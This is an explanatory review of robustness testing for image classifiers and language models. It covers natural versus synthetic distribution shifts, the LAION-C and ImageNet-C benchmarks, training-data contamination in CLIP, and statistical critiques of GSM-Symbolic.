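*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the 2020 study that introduced effective robustness, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. Developers had trained or designed 86 of them to be robust, for example with adversarial training or altered copies of the training images. They had trained another 30 on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set contains. The artificial tests included 38 kinds of corruption and several PGD attacks. The natural tests, which used only unaltered images, were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames.

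Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness, which is how much its accuracy under a shift exceeds what its accuracy on clean images predicts. Several models did much better than predicted on corrupted images but no better than predicted on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two results was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Resistance to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

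ImageNetV2 may be a poor test of the benefits of noise training, because its photographs are undamaged and Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to images that people also find harder to recognize. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural tests, so the choice of ImageNetV2 cannot be the whole explanation.

Two of the video tests are more like tests of stability under noise. Each takes a frame and its neighbours, which look nearly the same to a person, and scores the model on the frame where it does worst. Networks with adversarial training beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on the first test and 4.9 on the second. However, adversarial training had made them less accurate in general. On the worst frames, the ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without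 it on the first test, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

More training data was the main exception to the pattern, though the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A network trained with the help of 300 million Google images had 1.1, meaning its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.23, so more data did not always help.

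The correlation of 0.24 is for an average over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better. Accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of accuracy on newly collected photographs. Yet models trained on images with these changes had no substantial effective robustness on such photographs. Accuracy under a corruption can therefore help predict natural robustness even when training on that corruption does little to improve it, perhaps because something else, such as more varied training data, improves accuracy on both corrupted images and new photographs.

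### Drawings, blurry photographs and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found clearer benefits from training on artificial changes. They collected several kinds of natural test images to see which changes the training helped with. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, toys and embroideries, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 Flickr photographs, which the researchers found by adding the word "blurry" to object names in their searches. A third dataset has Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, which classifiers must label by type of business. Its training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and one of its test sets comes from France.

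The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel value by a random factor. Style transfer repaints the training images in the style of artworks. AugMix mixes several copies of an image, each altered in simple ways. DeepAugment passes images through another neural network whose internal workings the researchers have deliberately disturbed.

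| Training | Clean ImageNet | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% | not given |

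Every kind of training that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, but by less. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error rate by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. They also lowered it by almost 11 points on ImageNet-R, although none of the training images were toys or embroideries. The network trained with both had a slightly higher error rate on clean images than the ordinary network, so better general accuracy can't explain these gains. Training with speckle noise alone lowered the error rate by only about 2 points on each natural test.

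The error rate was about twice as high on the French shops as on the North American ones, whichever training method was used. AugMix did slightly better than ordinary training, and the other methods did worse. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the French pictures had different architecture and shop designs, which a network does not learn by learning to recognize blurred American shops.

They found a similar result with photographs of clothes. When the size of a garment in the picture, the camera angle or how much of the garment was hidden changed, an ordinary network's score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 out of 100. With AugMix, it fell from 80.4 to 57.3. AugMix raised both scores, but the gap between them was slightly wider.

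These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, who tested different natural changes. When they analysed ImageNet-R, they also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points. Whether training on artificial changes makes a model more robust to natural ones therefore depends on the natural change.

More recent evidence from street scenes favours artificial tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label each part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary city scenes. Their results on artificially corrupted images correlated very strongly with their results on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in adverse conditions. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions.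 That conclusion goes too far, because the study compared the models' overall performance, and models that are more accurate on clean images usually score higher on both kinds of test.

### Fine grain and broad patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain some of the uneven results by spatial frequency. Any image can be described mathematically as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and make up gradual changes in brightness. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and make up texture, sharp edges and grain.

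For each corruption c, they examined the difference between the damaged and original image, c(x) − x, and calculated the share of it that lies in the narrow stripes:

high-frequency share = ‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²,

where H removes everything except the highest frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the broad patterns.

If a network averages the brightness of a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and noise with σ = 0.1 affects each pixel independently, the errors largely cancel. The average then has a standard deviation of only 0.1/16, or about 0.006. But if fog adds 0.1 to every pixel, the average also rises by 0.1. A network can therefore learn to withstand noise by relying on broad patterns, which fog alters.

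Yin and colleagues found this trade-off in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One network was trained normally, another on images with added Gaussian noise, and a third with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes that its developers chose to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues left out AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because these also occur in the test. The table shows each network's accuracy, averaged over five severities for the damaged images.

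| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, even though accuracy on fog fell by almost 10 points. A developer who looked only at the average might install this network in a car and make the car's vision worse in fog. AutoAugment helped less with noise, but it also improved accuracy on fog and contrast.

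In a more direct test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues limited the noise to chosen frequencies and kept its total size the same. When the noise contained only the broadest patterns, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of networks trained on noise or adversarial inputs. With fine-grained noise, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one. It is unsurprising that both kinds of training had the same effect, because errors in noise and adversarial errors are linked.

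Frequency does not fully explain which changes a network learns to handle by training on noise. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise that had the same frequencies as fog, and it handled fog worse than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 90.9% in the lightest fog and 46.3% in the heaviest, compared with 96.1% and 74.3% for the ordinary network. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns contain most of the information in a photograph. How the patterns are arranged also matters, since random patches of light and dark can have the same frequencies as fog without looking like it.

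### How closely training resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked at resemblance more generally, starting with motion blur. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of a picture. None of the alterations was a blur, but networks trained on copies with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies look like a blurred picture when overlaid. Changes of colour gave no benefit.

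To measure such resemblance, they used a network that had been trained without any of these alterations. For an image change t, let f(t) be the average change that t causes in the last internal layer of this network. Two changes count as similar if they have similar effects there, even when different programs produce them. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖,

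where a runs over 100,000 random alterations that the training method could produce.

The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error rate stayed low unless almost none of the training images had impulse noise. A varied training method can therefore help with many corruptions, as long as it occasionally produces images close to each one.

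They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that the network tended to make fewer errors when its training images were closer to the corruption. Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the distance does not capture it well.

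This suggests that a method can score well on a benchmark because it happens to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests with corruptions chosen to be very different from the usual 15. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these. Some still did better than ordinary training, so part of what the networks had learned was more general.

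Mintun and colleagues used only artificial corruptions and did not test natural changes directly, but their result fits the pattern that Hendrycks and colleagues found. Simulated blur looks much like real blur, whereas no combination of shifts, colour changes and noise can reproduce the differences between American and French shops.

### Choosing which images to photograph again

Testing with noise may show which images are hardest for a model to classify when conditions get worse, even if it cannot show how the model will perform under every natural change. Photographing images again under many lighting and camera settings takes time, so a tester with a limited budget would want to start with the images most likely to be misclassified. Wei and colleagues tried to identify these images in advance for their 44 classifiers.

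In one study, researchers made 18 damaged copies of each image by applying nine kinds of artificial corruption, including Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at two severities. For every image that a classifier got right when undamaged, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct class over the 18 copies. They counted the images with the lowest averages as the riskiest. They then checked which images the classifier got wrong after the images had been shown on a screen or printed, and then photographed.

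The table shows the share of all failures found by testing only the riskiest 20% of images, under mild recapture conditions. Testing a random 20% of images would find 20% of the failures.

| Ranking of images | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |
| Probability on 18 gently altered copies | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the undamaged image | 58% | 36% |

Suppose a classifier gets 400 undamaged images right but fails on 40 of them after screen recapture. At these rates, testing 80 of the images would find about 27 of the failures if the images were chosen by the corruption ranking, 23 if chosen by the confidence ranking and 8 if chosen at random. The corruption ranking requires running the classifier 18 more times per image, but that usually costs far less than taking new photographs.

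The gently altered copies had small changes in geometry or brightness. They caused fewer errors than the corruptions did, so corruption may find more failures because of its strength as well as its type. Just the two severities of any single corruption type, including Gaussian noise, found more failures on average than all 18 gently altered copies.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the ranking identified individual images or only difficult classes. They gave each image the score of another image from the same class and measured how often a failing image ranked as riskier than one that stayed correct. With the images' own scores, this happened about 85% of the time for screens and 80% for prints. With the exchanged scores, it fell to 55% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the useful information in the scores was therefore about the particular image, not its class.

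The method stopped working in the worst conditions. Under extreme print recapture, it ranked a failing image as riskier than a correctly classified one only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Ranking is also less useful when nearly all images fail. If a classifier gets 90% of the images wrong, testing 20% of them can find at most 22% of the failures, even with a perfect ranking.

All these results come from one collection of 1,000 images, and the researchers first explored the ranking on the same images they used to evaluate it. The ranking's advantage over confidence remained when they swapped the two halves of the data. People have not yet checked whether the recaptured images still match their labels.

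### Predicting the accuracy of a whole model

A model's scores on corrupted images can help find the images it is likely to misclassify without predicting its overall accuracy. Suppose models A and B each classify the same 100 undamaged images correctly. Each image's score is the probability the model gives the correct class on corrupted copies of that image, and the scores average 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. After print recapture, A fails on its 20 lowest-scoring images and B fails on its 10 lowest-scoring images. Testing each model on its 20 lowest-scoring images would therefore find every failure. But A fails twice as often as B despite its higher average score, so the averages rank the two models wrongly.

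To study this second task separately, Wei and colleagues divided the 44 classifiers into ten groups, mostly by training method or data, and predicted each group's accuracy on mild recaptures from the results of the other nine. Predictions based on clean accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding ordinary results on corrupted images, such as accuracy and average confidence, reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

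Results on artificially corrupted images therefore helped to predict how well whole models would cope with recapture, even after accounting for clean accuracy. This is a better result than Taori and colleagues found for ImageNetV2. One likely reason is that photographing an image again changes its brightness, contrast and sharpness but not its content, and several of the nine corruptions do the same. Still, the predictions are typically off by about three points, so they can't reliably rank two models whose accuracies differ by only one or two.

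Following individual images from the undamaged to the corrupted version had been essential for finding vulnerable images, but it did not consistently improve predictions of a model's overall accuracy. When Wei and colleagues added measures such as how often a model's answer changed, predictions improved by 1.1 points for prints but became slightly worse for screens. The average loss of confidence on images that the model still classified correctly, which comes from one of the five response states, did not help consistently either. A tester who wants to predict overall accuracy would lose little by keeping only the ordinary totals.

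## Is a test still valid when the model has trained on similar distortions?

The test still measures how well the model handles those distortions, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones. Noise and blur were unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet's selected photographs, but models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have usually trained on both. Researchers have responded by inventing stranger distortions and by removing certain kinds of images from the training data to see how far accuracy falls.

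### Exposure and generalization

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Developers who trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs could easily follow this advice. It is much harder to follow with LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, because people often post blurred, grainy or heavily compressed pictures.

Suppose two skin-lesion classifiers are both 85% accurate on blurred photographs. Classifier A trained only on sharp pictures, and classifier B trained on many blurred ones. They are equally good for a clinic with a blurry camera. If the camera later starts putting stripes across every picture, A's result gives some reason to think it will handle them, because it has already handled one kind of distortion it hadn't trained on. B's result may show only that B learned to classify blurred pictures.

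*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark. It also notes that models pretrained on very large datasets resist distribution shift better, and takes this as a sign that what they learned is inherently more robust. Exposure to similar distortions during training could explain at least part of this result.

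But a model can still score poorly on distortions similar to those it trained on. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes altered these numbers, and could make a classifier that used them less accurate. Such edits are so common online that the models had very probably trained on examples. A low score on a familiar distortion therefore still shows a weakness, and only a high score is ambiguous.

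### Six distortions designed to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built the LAION-C test set from distortions they thought were too odd to be common even on the web.

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
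- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, but the task is to choose among only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people can do it too. There are 273 photographs per class and 131,040 distorted images in total. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models, though not all of them in every analysis.

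Nineteen people also took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each person judged 600 images, for a total of 11,400 judgements. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five intensities. For each distortion, the third column gives the highest score among the 18 models with published results. The last two columns give the accuracy of one large network, trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, before and after extra training on the six distortions.

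| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
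| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The 2024 versions of the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because only a few years earlier, people were far better than models at recognizing distorted images.

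### What the human comparison measures

The models' lead comes from the last three rows of the table. On the first three distortions, the best person and the best model score within five points of each other. The published average for the "best human observer", 55.2%, combines the top results of different people, because each participant worked on only two of the distortions.

A model can outperform people on images covered with stickers without recognizing the object. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use what remains of the background. A strip of water, for example, makes "boat" a good guess. The time limit may also have lowered people's scores, and they practiced on images with different distortions from those in the test.

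To see whether people and models fail on the same images, Li and colleagues used a measure called error consistency,

κ = (p − e)/(1 − e),

where p is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, chance alone gives e = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they actually agree on 70% of images, κ is 0.18/0.48, or 0.375. The highest values on LAION-C were about 0.45, well short of 1, so the models seem to work differently from people.

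How low 0.45 is depends on how well people agree with one another, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. This agreement cannot be measured with LAION-C because only one person judged each distorted image. Xu and colleagues used an older collection, in which four people judged images at each of 65 distortion settings, and found that no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

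They also propose to grade distortions by how hard people find them. For each setting, they convert every person's accuracy to a logit (the logarithm of the odds) and calculate

score = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images.

Suppose people's average logit on clean images is 2.94, which corresponds to 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a distortion lowers the average to 1.39, or 80%, its score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. Blur and noise with the same score are equally hard for people, but they may not be if a programmer has assigned them the same severity level. In 11 of the 65 settings, people did no better than guessing. The scale doesn't depend on any model's training data, so it would stay the same as those data grow, but it also can't show whether a model has trained on a distortion.

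### Is LAION-C really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. One is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, which easily found images with similar damage. The search shows that such images are present, but not how many there are, whether they helped any model, or whether the new distortions are absent. LAION probably contains some photographic mosaics and glitched images, because photographic mosaics are popular and Li and colleagues modelled their glitch effect on a public program for making glitched images.

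The second kind of evidence is that models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. But a photograph with nine-tenths of the object hidden would be hard even for a model that had trained on millions of similar images. Li and colleagues also chose the distortion intensities so that either people or a medium-sized network would be guessing at the highest level, so some of the difficulty comes from that choice.

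The extra training in the table helps to distinguish errors caused by lost information from errors caused by too little training on distorted images. Li and colleagues trained the network further on about 336,000 distorted copies of ImageNet training photographs. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. Most of its earlier errors were therefore avoidable. It still reached only 48% on the strongest mosaics, where the distortion may have destroyed information a model needs. The gain shows that the network had not already learned to handle these distortions well, but doesn't prove that it had never been trained on them.

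It also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its purpose if developers trained on it. Li and colleagues ask them not to, except for analysis. *Back to Source* (2026) instead uses the distortions to evaluate methods that keep adjusting a model to unlabelled images during the test. A good result there shows that the model adapts well after exposure to a distortion, but not that it could handle the distortion from the start.

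The third kind of evidence compares the image collections directly. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart two collections are in the averages and spread of these features. For a single feature with a normal distribution, it is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation in each collection. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

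So a typical LAION-C image is less like a typical web image. But rare images barely affect an average, and a few examples can be enough for a network to learn from, as Mintun and colleagues found with impulse noise. If one in 10,000 of 400 million web images were a mosaic, a network would have 40,000 mosaics to learn from. Even if a feature were ten units higher in mosaics than in other images, the mosaics would raise its overall average by only 0.001.

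LAION-C is probably less familiar to models than ImageNet-C, but the evidence doesn't prove that it is new to any particular model. The two tests often agree about which model is better. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the tests was 0.66, which means that they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

### Removing pictures from the training data

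Another way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove pictures like those in the test from the training data and train the model again. Several studies have done this with CLIP, an image-and-text model, using drawings, paintings and other renditions instead of noise or blur. CLIP had done unusually well on test sets of such pictures, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalize to styles it had not trained on.

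In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed only close matches from CLIP's training data. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was more similar than that. Doing this for six test sets removed about 12 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, fell from 50.2% to 44.1%. An ordinary ImageNet model with similar clean accuracy would score about 14%, so close matches seemed to explain little of CLIP's advantage.

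This procedure deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many other drawings in place. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected as photographs were photographs. That gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned test sets.

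| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy (last row), so the loss wasn't due to some other difference between the filtered photographs and ordinary web images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. Because a 98% threshold could let through about a million images that were not photographs, accuracy with no renditions at all might be even lower.

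On the unusual photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered web images. Exposure to drawings therefore explains much of CLIP's success with drawings, but not its success with odd viewpoints and scenes, many of which presumably remained in the filtered photographs.

Varied training data can help a model handle a style missing from that data, though less than examples of the style itself would. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on chosen mixtures of images and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches from the test collection, raised the score to 30.1%. Also including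 sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%.

When the training data included sketches of some objects but not the tested ones, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to expect only certain objects in sketch form. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

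None of these experiments removed blurred or noisy pictures from the training data, so they don't measure how much exposure to such pictures contributes to a web-trained model's score on ImageNet-C. The results on sketches show only that exposure can contribute a lot.

### Realistic damage or unfamiliar damage

Distortions that are both realistic and new to a model are hard to find, because realistic ones tend to be on the web already, and those strange enough to be missing from it may never occur in use. For example, LAION-C includes images redrawn as bent vertical lines, but a clinic's camera will not do that to a photo of a mole. A high score on LAION-C is useful to the clinic only if the ability to cope with such images carries over to unforeseen real faults. Li and colleagues offer the test as a proxy for unforeseen problems, but their experiments do not check whether it works as one,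 and training on one kind of damage often fails to help with a very different kind.

Filtering blurred images out of the training data avoids the problem, because blur is then new to the model when it is tested. But this requires training a new model from scratch, which took several days on four to eight processors for each of the CLIP models in the 2024 study. An outside tester cannot do this for a commercial model with undisclosed training data.

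Whether a test is still valid after a model has trained on similar distortions depends on the claim it is meant to support. A clinic whose camera produces blurred pictures needs to know how accurate the classifier is on them, whether or not it trained on blurred pictures. Such training is a sensible precaution in that case. It does matter if a developer claims that a model will handle new kinds of distortion, or that a new design generalizes better than an older one. If the new model trained on web images and the old one on ImageNet, the new model's higher score on ImageNet-C could be due entirely to its training data.

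Training on the test photographs themselves is a separate problem, and it undermines even the clinic's narrower claim, because the model may have memorized the answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images in the web dataset LAION and of 2.67% in ImageNet's own training set, so the problem is not confined to web data.

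## How is robustness tested in language models, agents and robots?

Testers make some changes to a language model's input that should not affect the correct answer, such as rewording a question, and others that should, such as changing a number. A language model's output is partly random, so testers run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from chance. With agents and robots, they introduce changes both before the system starts and while it is working, because one early error can affect every later step.

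### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Even a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning, so testers use edits whose effect on the correct answer they know. The table shows seven such edits to the question "Ana buys 4 notebooks at $3 each. How much does she pay?"

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "Ana buys 4 notebokos" | still $12 |
| Paraphrase | "What do 4 notebooks cost Ana at $3 apiece?" | still $12 |
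| Formatting | the whole question in capitals | still $12 |
| Renamed person | Omar instead of Ana | still $12 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the notebooks are blue." | still $12 |
| Altered number | 5 notebooks instead of 4 | now $15 |
| Added condition | "The shop takes $2 off the bill." | now $10 |

A model that always answers $12 passes the first five tests and fails only the last two. A model that uses every number in the problem may pass the last two but fail the one with the blue notebooks.

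The same type of edit can change the correct answer to one question but not another. Replacing Ana with Omar doesn't change the answer, but replacing Paris with Rome in a question about the city's river does. People therefore have to check such edits, as they did for AdvGLUE.

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that combines four kinds of test. Subpopulations are existing examples that share a feature, such as a negation. Transformations are edits like those in the table, attacks search for edits that fool the model, and evaluation sets are collections of examples that test a particular ability. In one demonstration, the language model BERT classified pairs of sentences by whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 90.9% on ordinary examples, 75.4% after a program had substituted synonyms, and 65.8% with keyboard errors.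 Some of the drop with synonyms may come from substitutions that changed the correct answer.

Logic problems avoid this difficulty because a program can calculate the correct answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a test in which seven reasoning models decide whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each setting has ten lists, each written in six wordings, and separate tests add irrelevant conditions or change the order. A model that answers "yes" too often can score deceptively well, so models must also supply values that satisfy the conditions. Six wordings of one list provide less evidence than six different lists would.

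### Separating the effect of a change from chance

Suppose a tester runs each prompt twice and gets the same answer 92% of the time, but only 89% of the time when the two runs use different paraphrases. Only three of the 11 points of disagreement can be attributed to the paraphrase, because the other eight appear even when the wording stays the same. A tester who had run each wording only once would attribute all 11 to the paraphrase.

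For a single question, let p(a) be the probability of answer a with the original wording and q(a) its probability with the paraphrase. Two runs of the original agree with probability Σ p(a)², two runs of the paraphrase with probability Σ q(a)², and one run of each with probability Σ p(a)q(a). The extra disagreement is therefore

½ [ Σ p(a)² + Σ q(a)² ] − Σ p(a)q(a) = ½ Σ [ p(a) − q(a) ]².

This is zero if the paraphrase leaves every probability unchanged, and positive otherwise.

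A paraphrase that adds only three points of disagreement can lower accuracy by much more. Suppose a model answers every question in a yes-or-no test correctly in the original wording. With the paraphrase, it answers 60% of the questions correctly on every run and each of the others correctly on only 73% of runs. Runs with the same wording then agree 100% of the time for the original and 84% for the paraphrase, an average of 92%, while runs with different wordings agree 89% of the time. The difference in agreement is three points, but accuracy has fallen by 11 points, from 100% to 89%. Testers therefore need to compare accuracy as well as agreement.

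Many testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness, but a single answer then doesn't show how close the model was to producing a different one.

### GSM-Symbolic: old problems with new numbers

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, is so widely used that models may have trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 variants of each, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

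Accuracy varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names caused less variation than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the originals were in the models' training data.

They also added conditions that change the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces that to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition. But these questions also need more steps, so the fall reflects greater difficulty as well as any lack of robustness.

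Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically. Critics soon questioned the statistics behind this. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance alone. Llama3-8B answered 74% of the original questions correctly. If each answer were an independent draw with that chance of success, the standard deviation for a set would be

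√(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 4.4 percentage points,

and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 20 points apart. The actual gap was about 12. It was probably smaller because every set used the same 100 templates, and a model that always solves the easy ones and never the hard ones would get the same score each time. The spread is therefore not evidence that the model is unusually fragile.

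The variants may also contain harder arithmetic. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini has an 82.1% chance of doing all three calculations correctly with the template's numbers and an 86.6% chance with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, but this is only one template, and the others may not have the same fault.

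Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole benchmark and found that its numbers tend to be larger than those in the original questions. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy on the variants, and four of those changes were no longer significant after correcting for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

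The other 12 models may still have lost a few points, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably. The 21 models on the same side of the range are not 21 independent pieces of evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers, every model looks better on them.

The prompt's format also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats, and for five of the eight models the change was no longer significant in any of them. Llama-3-8B did much worse in some of these formats and often gave no answer, so a test meant to measure reasoning can end up measuring how well a model follows instructions.

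### Irrelevant clauses in word problems

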